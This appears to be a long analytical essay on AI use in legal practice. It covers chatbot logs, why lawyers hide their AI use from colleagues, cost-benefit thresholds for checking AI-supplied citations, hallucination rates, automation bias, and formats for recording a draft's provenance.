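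Refusing to keep logs offers less protection than it seems to. Heppner's exchanges were found on his own devices, so an employer's decision not to log would have made no difference to someone like him. A firm that expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant records, and deleting logs then is much riskier than never having made them.

A firm that keeps no log also loses evidence that could help it. With one, Deloitte could have shown its client which footnotes the chatbots had completed. For a law firm, the best compromise is probably to log exchanges on accounts with confidential terms, keep each case's exchanges with its papers, and delete the rest on a fixed schedule.

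### Reading a log before anything goes wrong

Most people open a log only after someone has found an error. An investigator can use it to find out where a citation came from and what else the same person asked that week. Logs are less useful to a supervisor reviewing a draft due on Friday, because they take a long time to read.

Suppose the people working on a 6,000-word brief had 40 exchanges with a chatbot, averaging 500 words each. The log would be 20,000 words long, more than three times the length of the brief, and the partner would need 80 minutes to read it at 250 words a minute. In about the same time, the partner could check eight cases at ten minutes each, and reading the cases would reveal actual errors. An AI agent that searches and drafts for an hour could leave a much longer log.

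Logs also contain things that a supervisor should not read. People ask work chatbots about their health, their pay and points of law they think they should already know. If associates learn that partners browse the logs, some of them will use a chatbot on their own phones, and the firm will lose the records it most needs. In Europe, data protection law limits how far an employer can monitor staff.

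A targeted search avoids most of the cost and much of the intrusion. Before a brief goes out, software could search the firm's logs for each of its citations and list only those that a chatbot had supplied. It could then check the firm's legal database history to see whether anyone had opened those cases. The partner would get a short list without seeing anyone's other questions to the chatbot.

If the partner had used the firm's chatbot for the Friday brief, this search would flag the partner's three citations as unopened. Someone would look them up and discover that one of the cases did not exist. The search would miss the other bad citation, a real case that does not support the sentence it is cited for, because co-counsel's prompts are in another firm's log and nothing would connect that case with a chatbot. Anyone who checked the database history for that case might see that the associate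 had opened it and assume that the associate had read it.

A supervisor has the strongest reason to search a log after a warning and before sending anything else. In Lacey, about two hours passed between Wilner's email and the "corrected" brief, which still contained AI errors. Copeland, who had used the tools himself, could have searched his own history in that time if the tools had kept it. Comparing 27 citations with the chatbots' answers would have taken perhaps half an hour and shown his colleagues which of the remaining cases they needed to read.

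## Why people do not tell colleagues they used AI

Nobody would have needed a log in Lacey if Copeland's email of April 9 had said that AI had supplied part of the outline. Such a disclosure takes a few seconds to write, but it may make a colleague respect the writer less, and the recipient of the draft gets most of the benefit.

Some people who don't mention using AI aren't trying to hide it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which workers assumed that clients could recognize AI use, and so disclosed it only passively, even when the clients wanted to be told. Other people forget, or think that help with wording is too minor to mention. The rest choose not to tell their colleagues, and experiments have measured some of the disadvantages they would face if they did.

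### The penalty for telling

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less when they learned the designers used AI. Trust still fell when people heard that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

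Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* describes a smaller follow-up from 2026. Ninety-four people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a notice dismissing a coworker. Those who saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, while the others gave him 2.81. The difference was 0.46 times the typical spread of individual scores (d = 0.46), so about 63 percent of the time, a random person who hadn't heard about ChatGPT would trust the director more than a random person who had. People probably mind AI less in a research memo than in a dismissal notice.

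Workers seem to expect this reaction. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people tested both what AI users fear and what others think of them. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes each one:

- 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. The AI group expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool.
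- 1,215 people rated fictional employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent, so the objection wasn't simply to needing help.
- 1,718 people chose between job candidates, with their own pay depending on the candidate's performance. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer daily users.
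- 1,006 people judged candidates for particular tasks. The penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI.

The last two experiments suggest that reactions to AI use depend a lot on who is judging, and studies of software engineers support this. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Reviewers who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower (d = −0.31), and the penalty was largest for women and older workers. But it came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (d = −0.46), and was close to zero among those who had (d = −0.02).

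*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment at Microsoft, where 97.8 percent of the 447 participating engineers used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels. Saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how competent the author seemed (d = −0.07), and the result rules out a penalty as large as the one in the earlier experiment. Some engineers may have missed the label in the short message above the code, but reviewers mentioned AI about four times as often when the label was present.

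The penalty for disclosing AI use probably shrinks where everyone uses AI, but it hasn't disappeared everywhere. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and the effect was stronger among younger participants, who might have been expected to mind less.

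Nearly all these experiments asked people to judge strangers. Reif thinks the penalty may be weaker between people who already know each other's work. Vahedy had worked at Copeland's firm and thought highly of it, so a line disclosing the use of AI might have done Copeland very little harm.

### Is it worse to be found out?

Schilke says that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the AI use than when the user discloses it. But only people who get caught suffer that larger loss. A purely selfish person would multiply the loss from exposure by the chance of exposure, and compare the result with the loss from telling. If the loss from exposure is three times the loss from telling, silence is better for them whenever the chance of exposure is below a third.

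For the partner who pasted three chatbot citations into the Friday brief, the chance of exposure could be much lower than that. At the error rate of the best models in *NitiBench+*, at least one of three citations would be invented about 0.6 percent of the time. If nothing else could give the partner away, exposure would have to be more than 160 times as bad for the partner as telling before silence became the worse choice. With the legally trained model in the same test, the chance would be about 30 percent, and exposure would have to be only about three and a half times as bad. Counting real cases that don't support the argument would raise both percentages.

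A lawyer who loses a client or a license might well think exposure is 160 times worse than an awkward email. Exposure also harms colleagues of the person who kept quiet. LoDuca and Cranford were penalized along with the colleagues who had used ChatGPT, and local counsel on the Friday brief would be too.

People who tell colleagues they used AI may not be believed about how much they used it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up their own money to punish peers who had used language models. They punished people who reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could see. An associate who says "I only used it for the headings" may meet the same suspicion.

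Some evidence favors disclosure. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), *LLM or Human?* (2026), an experiment with research summaries, found that readers speculated about a text's origins when it carried no statement about AI, and that a disclosure settled their suspicions and increased trust. An associate whose partner already assumes that juniors use AI may therefore gain by being open about it.

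### How many people keep quiet

According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 57 percent of employees admit hiding their AI use and presenting its output as their own. The university and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries for the study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The 57 percent presumably refers to employees who use AI, since only 58 percent intentionally used it at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The figure also covers everything from never mentioning ChatGPT to flatly denying its use.

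*Shadow AI?* (BetaNews, January 2026) reports a survey in which 45 percent of workers had used AI without telling a manager. Their reasons included unclear rules and fear of being seen as lazy, less competent or a cheat. A quarter admitted exaggerating their AI skills, so some offices apparently make people want to seem skilled with AI but not dependent on it.

Most figures on whether lawyers disclose AI use are about clients, and there seems to be no good survey of how often lawyers hide it from each other. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers embracing AI but leaving clients in the dark* (2026) reports on surveys of more than 500 legal professionals and 500 members of the public in the UK and Ireland. It found that 89 percent of the lawyers used AI and 81 percent of firms said they disclosed it to clients at least occasionally, but only 7 percent of clients remembered their lawyer mentioning it. These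 clients were not those of the lawyers surveyed, and some of their cases may have involved no AI. Even so, the gap suggests that many firms disclose AI use rarely, or in documents that clients don't read.

Surveys like these also depend on people admitting to something they are hiding. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the economist Alex Imas describes asking students about their own AI use and other people's. About 60 percent said they used it, but almost 90 percent said others did. KQED points out that the students may have underreported their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both.

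A list experiment can partly get around people's reluctance to admit they used AI. Researchers show everyone a list of harmless statements, add the sensitive one to half the lists, and ask each person only how many are true of them. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies, without revealing anyone's answer. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method with 1,996 online research participants and asked another 504 directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Bar associations could do the same with lawyers. A single firm of 200 would learn little, because with four harmless statements that each apply to about half the staff, the estimate could easily be off by 30 percentage points.

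### Bans, billing and looking capable

Where AI is banned, telling a colleague that you used it means admitting you broke a rule, as it would have for Reeves and for the intern in Judge Neals's chambers. Many people are in that position. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) found that 34 percent of professionals use AI tools their organization hasn't approved, and almost half the employees in the Melbourne survey admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy.

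Having no policy may not be much better, because an associate then has to guess how a partner will react. In a survey reported by LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026), 43 percent of respondents said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans for one. Only 9 percent said it had a written policy that it actively enforced.

Hourly billing gives lawyers another reason to keep quiet about using AI. Suppose a memo that used to take eight hours takes two with AI, at $400 an hour. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 says that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually spend, so the bill should fall from $3,200 to $800. An associate with an annual target for billable hours then has to make up the other six hours with other work. An associate who records eight hours anyway has to hide the AI use from both the partner and the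 client, and a partner who does not want to cut the bill has a reason not to ask whether the associate used AI.

One company's chief legal officer, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Great AI disconnect*, fears that firms will use AI to save time but "continue to bill for the hypothetical amount". Four in ten law firm respondents in Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice* (2026) said their firm doesn't disclose lawyers' AI use on bills at all. A fixed fee would remove the associate's problem of how many hours to bill, though the client might ask why the fee hasn't fallen. Nobody seems to have measured whether lawyers who bill by the hour hide their AI use more than those who don't.

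Juniors also want to look capable, and they start at a disadvantage. The Microsoft engineers who ignored the AI label rated the same code lower when its author was junior. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) worried that others would assume AI had written most of the code, "thus discounting my contribution". Freelancers' next job depends on the last client's review (*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, 2026), so they may feel this pressure even more strongly.

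The best evidence on what people fear when they hide their AI use comes from a field experiment, Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026). Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorize images with AI recommendations, and offered the best of them better-paid work. The freelancers changed their answers to match the AI 30.5 percent of the time when the evaluator saw only their accuracy, but 26.2 percent when the evaluator could see how often they made these changes. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. Assuring evaluators that the workers had strong records didn't help.

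Almog also let the freelancers choose which of their strengths to highlight in public feedback. When the feedback would also show how much they relied on AI, the share who highlighted confidence in their own judgment more than doubled. They had reason to worry that relying on AI would count against them. When some of them later rated other workers, they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on finding an accurate worker.

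The freelancers couldn't hide their use of AI, so they used it less. An associate who uses a chatbot on a personal phone can get the help and keep a reputation for good judgment. An associate who uses only the firm's logged system may, like the freelancers, turn down good advice from the AI.

### What might get people to tell

Four remedies come up repeatedly, and each changes a different part of the decision whether to disclose AI use. None seems to have been tested in a controlled trial with colleagues who pass drafts to each other.

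| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use AI, with a duty to tell | Telling is no longer a confession | Journals, conferences and universities have tried it, with mixed results |
| A default assumption that AI was used | Telling no longer sets anyone apart | Only proposed for offices, with indirect support from the Microsoft experiment |
| A question the receiver must ask | Staying quiet now requires a lie | Courts do it after errors; untested as a routine between colleagues |
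| Protection for reporting an error early | Owning up becomes cheaper than waiting | Only proposed for AI-drafted work |

A disclosure requirement does little if people can easily ignore it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70 percent of 5,114 journals had AI policies, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. Yet only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI help with writing. In early 2025, the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

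People may be more likely to disclose AI use if they have a set place to do it. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference that encouraged a separate section for them, and in 40 percent of papers at another conference, which also offered a checklist. Computer scientists may be more relaxed about AI, so the format can't be assumed to explain all of this disclosure. Many of the statements were also of little use. Ninety-five ICLR papers used the same statement, and 96.5 percent of the disclosures there mentioned editing the text, one of the least embarrassing uses to admit.

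Students have more to lose by disclosing AI use than researchers submitting a paper do. QS Insights Magazine describes a study at King's Business School in London in which 74 percent of students who had used AI didn't declare it, even though a mandatory form prompted them to. An associate hoping for promotion is probably closer to the students' position than to the researchers'.

A partner could assume by default that every draft is partly AI-written, much as Torvalds proposed to do with AI-driven fixes to Linux. This should reduce the stigma, but the engineers at Microsoft stopped minding AI because they used it themselves, and an announcement from a partner may not have the same effect. The assumption also wouldn't show which parts came from AI, and it is unfair to an associate who wrote the whole draft and may now struggle to convince anyone of that.

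Many people who would happily say nothing about using AI don't want to lie about it, so asking them directly can get an honest answer. Asking worked with Copeland, though apparently not with the contractor in Alberta. "Which parts came from AI?" is probably easier to answer honestly than "You didn't use ChatGPT, did you?" A firm could also require people to ask at every hand-off. Under such a rule, Cranford could have asked Reeves, his boss, without seeming to accuse him.

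Under a long-standing aviation program, an American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can generally avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to NASA within ten days. A law firm could similarly promise not to discipline anyone who reports a doubtful citation before filing, or within a day of a warning. The promise wouldn't bind a judge, but judges already tend to be more lenient when lawyers admit mistakes promptly, as Castel's remarks in Mata suggest.

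One objection to promising forgiveness to people who own up is that they will check their work less. A firm could limit the promise to occasional mistakes and exclude anyone who lies when asked. The promise should also cover not having read the cases, since associates usually find that more embarrassing to admit than using AI.

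## Does knowing a draft is AI-written improve the review?

People who admit to using AI tend to lose some of their colleagues' respect. In return, disclosure is supposed to improve the review, but it does so only if it changes what the reviewer does. A partner who already planned to read all 30 cases in a brief gains little from knowing which ones a chatbot supplied.

### When origin should change the checking

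Suppose a claim has a chance p of being wrong, a check costs c, and an error that gets through causes a loss L. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. The check is worth making when that is more than it costs, which is when

p > c / L

The figures in this example are invented. A bad citation that reaches the court costs $20,000 in sanctions, extra work and damage to the client's case. A person gets 0.5 percent of citations wrong, and a chatbot gets 10 percent wrong. Checking whether a case exists costs $50 of somebody's time, and reading it to see whether it supports the point costs $400.

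| Check | Cost | Threshold (c / L) | Person's citation (0.5%) | Chatbot's citation (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | $50 | 0.25% | Check | Check |
| Does it support the point? | $400 | 2% | Skip | Check |

The error rates for people and chatbots are both above 0.25 percent, so the reviewer should look up every citation regardless of who wrote the draft. The argument that a signature is enough works well for this check. But the threshold for reading a cited case lies between the two rates, so that decision depends on whether a person or a chatbot wrote the draft. Reading a case costs $400 and avoids an expected loss of $100 if a person cited it, or $2,000 if a chatbot did.

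In the 30-citation brief, 21 citations came from chatbots and nine from the associate. A reviewer who knew only the average error rate, about 7 percent, would read all 30 cases at a cost of $12,000. A reviewer who knew which citations came from chatbots would read only those 21 for $8,400 and accept an expected loss of $900 on the other nine, for a net saving of $2,700.

Now suppose only the partner's three citations came from a chatbot. The average falls to 1.45 percent, so a reviewer who doesn't know which three they are reads none of the citations and faces an expected loss of $8,700. Knowing which three to read cuts the total cost to $3,900. Provenance is worth more in this brief than in the one with far more AI content, because without it the reviewer skips the citations that most need reading.

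Knowing that AI wrote a draft also matters less once somebody has read the cases it cites. If an associate reads the 21 cases a chatbot cited and catches nine in ten errors, the chance that any remaining citation is wrong falls to about 1 percent. The partner can then reasonably skip reading the cases, if the partner knows the associate read them.

### What the model leaves out

The loss is the least certain input. *Commit or Abstain?*, which tests AI models on matching citations to holdings, found no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review, and used ratios of 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. At a ratio of 10, the threshold would be 10 percent, and even the chatbot's citations would be borderline. The loss also varies within a brief, so the case that the whole argument rests on is worth reading no matter who found it.

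The model also uses one error rate for two kinds of error. A person who cites a case has usually seen it somewhere, so the human rate for invented cases must be well below 0.5 percent and could be below the threshold for a $50 lookup. This hardly matters if software does the lookup for ten cents, because the threshold is then 0.0005 percent.

If a check catches only a share r of errors, the threshold rises to c / (r × L), so a reading that catches half of them is worth $400 only when the chance of error is above 4 percent. Even specialists miss errors in their own field. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 200 radiology reports with planted errors, in which senior radiologists found 89.3 percent of the errors and their less senior colleagues found 80 percent.

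Software is much better at some checks than others. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) planted errors in real legal citations and gave them to 14 model configurations. The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They often missed these errors because the wrong page's topic was close enough. Software also raises false alarms, which cost money. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal search tools, and it found 84.4 percent of planted errors, but its scores imply that about six in ten of its flags were wrong.

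Errors also come in clusters. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 percent of citations wrong on average, but all the errors fall in one session out of 20, where 20 percent of the citations are wrong. One percent is below the threshold, so the reviewer reads none of the cases. If one citation turns out to be wrong, the chance of error for every other citation from that session rises to 20 percent. The reviewer can act on this only if they know which other citations came from the same session. In Lacey, the lawyers knew of two errors and treated them as isolated slips.

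Finally, the model covers only claims that are in the document. A chatbot asked for supporting cases may leave out a contrary one, and checking the citations will not reveal it. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, makes the same point about omissions, which a reader has to notice without any text to prompt them.

### How often legal AI gets things wrong

The best-known hallucination rates for legal research products come from a Stanford study of the products as they stood in 2024. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the rates as 17 percent for Lexis+ AI, 33 percent for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43 percent for GPT-4. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with these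 numbers, since the products have changed. It also mentions United States v. Farris, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

A more recent test shows why such percentages shouldn't go straight into the model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems that search a set of legal texts and have a language model write an answer from what they find. The newest of these language models was GPT-5. Between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law.

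The model requires the share of claims that are unsupported, but headlines usually give the share of answers that contain an unsupported claim. One of the better systems had an unsupported claim in a fifth of its answers on European data protection law, but those answers averaged 18 claims each, and only 1.5 percent of the claims were unsupported. With the invented figures above, a reviewer would read everything if they used 20 percent and nothing if they used 1.5 percent.

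The best current models may be well below that for statutes, as *NitiBench+* suggests, but case law seems to be harder. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested OpenAI's older o3 and found errors in 66.9 percent of its references to precedents and 14.8 percent of its references to statutes. So a partner who knows a chatbot's error rate on statutes doesn't know its error rate on cases, which make up most of a brief.

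The human error rate of 0.5 percent may be too low. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an industry benchmark, tested ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and a group of lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. The lawyers could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers 69 percent. These scores aren't error rates, since answers also earned marks for good sources and clear writing, and the lawyers lost marks for short answers. Vendors could also withdraw before publication. Still, these results make it hard to assume that a junior's research is 20 times as reliable as a chatbot's.

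Some medical evidence supports this. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-ray reports in which reviewers accepted 70.5 percent of the AI's reports and 73.3 percent of the radiologists'. They judged that the AI had missed something in 18.5 percent of cases and the radiologists in 17.8 percent. With rates this close, the threshold will rarely fall between them, and a hospital would have little reason to check one kind of report more carefully than the other.

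### How a chatbot's mistakes differ from a junior's

Even if AI and human drafts had equal error rates, knowing a draft's origin could still help a reviewer decide what to look for. A junior who can't find a case usually says so or leaves a gap. *Commit or Abstain?* gave six language models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 items, none of the holdings was right and "none of these" was an option, but the models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those items. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may well do better. Still, a very common complaint about AI drafts is that they give a confident answer where a junior would have left a gap.

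Chatbots may also cite cases that a partner has never heard of. Liu and colleagues found that early ChatGPT models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations per case, compared with 105 for one later model. An experienced litigator might spot a wrong description of a landmark case from memory, but not of an obscure one.

Experienced reviewers also interpret oddities differently depending on who wrote them. A game developer interviewed for *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) explained that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, because somebody made the effort to write it, whereas such code from an AI just looks strange. Similarly, an obscure 1974 case in an associate's brief suggests an afternoon of research, and a partner who doesn't know that a chatbot supplied the case will wrongly credit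 the associate with that research.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the test should be whether an authority supports a claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of a case. Junior lawyers get these things wrong too. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in one public tracker, about 42 percent, involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. A reviewer who is told that AI wrote a draft and only looks for fake cases will miss those errors.

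### What reviewers do when they see an AI label

One assumption in the model is that a reviewer who knows where a passage came from will use that information sensibly. Most experiments that test similar assumptions come from software.

The most encouraging result is from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing code written by GitHub Copilot, with 12 bugs to fix. They told half the participants where the code came from. The informed group fixed 57.7 percent of the bugs, compared with 44.6 percent for the others. They also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the code.

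That is a sizeable improvement from one sentence of information, but the study had 14 people in each group and used an old version of Copilot. The informed group also seems to have used Copilot more while fixing the bugs, which may account for some of the difference. The informed group still left more than four in ten bugs unfixed.

Khojah and colleagues had 32 professionals from 20 organizations review four Python files while an eye tracker followed their gaze. People had written all the code, but some sections carried a prompt and a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Reviewers spent longer on labeled code, up to 60 percent longer on one complex section. However, their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they were no more thorough. Several participants believed they had read the labeled code more carefully.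 The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the reviewers found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

The AI label didn't affect the Microsoft engineers' ratings or how many comments they left. The "junior" label lowered their ratings but didn't lead to more comments, so reviewers can apparently think worse of a piece of work without checking it any harder. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues don't report how many the reviewers caught.

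A label can also make people reject sound work. Butler and colleagues cite an older study in which engineers rejected patches labeled as machine-made more often than those labeled as human. The machine in that study worked without a human author, so the result may not apply to a colleague who used a chatbot. By contrast, one test manager in the eye-tracking study trusted the logic of AI code more than that of human code, and so gave it less attention unless there was time to spare.

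Too much trust is the better documented problem in medicine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

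When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and very experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. All of them believed the suggestion came from AI, but that wasn't enough to protect them from the error. The experiment didn't include suggestions from a human colleague, which the radiologists might have followed just as readily. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

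A partner reviewing a draft is in a similar position to those radiologists, because the partner sees the draft's description of a case before reading the case itself. One precaution would be to read the relevant pages of the case before reading what the brief says about them. This takes no longer, but it is awkward to do for 30 cases.

None of these experiments tested supervising lawyers, and none measured whether a label helps people find errors in prose. The question is open even for code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves to future research whether provenance traces improve review, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether reviewers approve AI-written and human-written code differently.

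A useful experiment for law would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give 100 partners the same brief with ten planted errors, mark the chatbot's passages for half of the partners, and set a realistic time limit. They would also need to count the errors found in the unmarked passages, because a partner with two hours who spends longer on the marked passages has less time for the rest.

For now, the best guess is that telling reviewers only that AI was used makes them look longer and perhaps find somewhat more, and that more specific information would help more. In the eye-tracking study, the label included the prompt, which gave reviewers something definite to check. Of the 32 reviewers, 14 used it, some by comparing the code with what the user had asked for.

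### Will it matter less as models improve?

Knowing whether a chatbot or an associate wrote the draft affects a partner's decision to read a cited case only while the partner's threshold for checking lies between their two error rates. If chatbots are wrong less than 2 percent of the time about whether a case supports the point, a partner using the invented figures above would treat their citations like an associate's. That may not be far off for a firm with the best current models.

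Progress has been uneven, though. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models invent the names of software packages. The five models tested in 2026 had rates from 3.63 to 5.02 percent, all higher than the 3.59 percent of the best 2024 model. Newer models exist, but an associate may be using an older or cheaper one. The three models in *NitiBench+* fell on both sides of the partner's 2 percent threshold for reading. As AI use becomes universal, knowing which tool someone used will probably help a reviewer more than knowing that they used one.

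Knowing a draft's origin also matters less as checks get cheaper, because at a low enough cost it is worth checking everything. The models in *Commit or Abstain?* cost less than a dollar per thousand questions. But cheap checks miss some errors, and how many they miss still depends on the draft's origin. In Verma's test on briefs, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort caught 82 percent of wrong page references and flagged 14.4 percent of good citations. If it did as well on unsupported citations generally, a chatbot's citation that passed would still have a 2.3 percent chance of being wrong, and a person's about 0.1 percent. The partner should still read the chatbot's citation and skip the person's, but the chatbot's is only just worth reading, and a slightly better checker would make both safe to skip.

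Better models may also make reviewers worse at catching errors. Ten correct suggestions were enough to win the radiologists' trust. A partner whose associates use a model that gets one citation in 500 wrong could go months without seeing an error, and might then stop opening the cited cases. The expected loss per citation would be small, but the partner would be unlikely to notice if an associate switched to a weaker tool.

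Lower error rates don't help with witness statements, which have to be the witness's own account. For ordinary research, the advice could eventually reverse. If juniors got 3 percent of citations wrong and chatbots 0.2 percent, the threshold would again lie between the two rates, and the partner should spend the $400 on the cases the junior found without help.

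## What should travel with a draft at each hand-off

However accurate models become, the person who receives a draft has limited time and must decide what to check. With the 30-citation brief, co-counsel, the associate and the partner together knew which cases nobody had read, but none of them wrote it down, so local counsel signed without knowing. A short note listing those cases would have told local counsel what to check.

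### Three notes a sender could attach

The shortest note is a yes-or-no label stating that someone used AI. A passage-by-passage account shows which parts came from a chatbot and what the user asked for. A verification record lists each claim with its source, who opened that source, and what they found. Each would have let local counsel do something different on Friday afternoon:

| Note | What it would contain | What local counsel could do |
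|---|---|---|
| Label | AI helped with this brief | Distrust all 30 citations equally |
| Passage account | 18 citations came from one chatbot and three from another | Read those 21 cases first |
| Verification record | The associate read nine cases and confirmed that 18 others exist; nobody opened the last three | Look up the three at once, then read the 21 that nobody has read |

A label disclosing AI use would have worked well on co-counsel's outline, because all 18 citations came from a chatbot and the associate would have known to distrust every one. The label would have stopped being useful once the associate added nine cases that somebody had read, because it wouldn't have shown which citations came from the chatbot.

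The passage account and the verification record list the same 21 cases only because nobody had read any of the chatbots' citations. If the associate had read ten of co-counsel's 18, the passage account would still list all 21 cases, which would cost $8,400 to read at the invented price of $400 each. The verification record would list only the 11 unread cases, which would cost $4,400. It would also cover a citation that someone copied from an old brief without AI.

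But a verification record alone doesn't show why an unread citation might be wrong, or that someone asked a chatbot for only one side of an argument. A receiver therefore probably needs at least a verification record with an extra column for where each citation came from. People should be allowed to write "unknown" in that column, as Copeland would have had to, because a guess is worse than no answer.

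### What research publishing has tried

Academics have designed several detailed forms for disclosing AI use. GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, is a checklist of the tasks a researcher gave to AI, the stage of the research, how the researcher used the output, and the version of the tool. An online generator turns the answers into a statement for the paper. Its designers concede in Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT* that it "cannot guarantee verification". *Why AI transparency is not enough*, also in Leiden Madtrics, objects that the designers never explain what editors and reviewers should do with the information. That objection seems fair, because a reviewer who learns that AI helped with the literature search still doesn't know which references to check.

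Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, tested a similar form with 31 academics. Each wrote a disclosure for one of their own papers without help, then filled in the form, which asks how much AI contributed to each of six activities, such as coding and drafting. The researchers scored the statements on six items:

| Item in the statement | Without the form | With the form |
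|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI use | 77% | 84% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper AI was used | 16% | 81% |
| How much it contributed | 13% | 74% |
| Authors' responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% |

With the form, the average statement went from 1.90 items to 4.42, and the researchers estimate that filling it in takes five to ten minutes. Everyone used the form second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The scores measure how complete a statement is, not whether it is true or whether anyone verified the AI's output.

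One participant's two statements about the same paper show why a form can be better than a blank box. In the first, the participant mentioned only grammar edits with ChatGPT and said the authors had written all the content. In the second, the participant said AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. The omission may not have been deliberate. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had written with AI often misremembered, a week later, which ideas and sentences were their own. People should therefore fill in a record as they work.

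Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, keeps the origin of a text separate from its review. The core model gives each document, section or paragraph three codes:

- Form, from F0 to F4, for how much the text was edited, from no change to a complete restructuring
- Generation, from G0 (a person wrote it) through G2 (a simple prompt) to G5 (a multi-step pipeline)
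- Evaluation, from E0 (no review) through E1 (automated review only), E2 (partial human review) and E3 (full human review) to E4 (independent or multi-stage validation)

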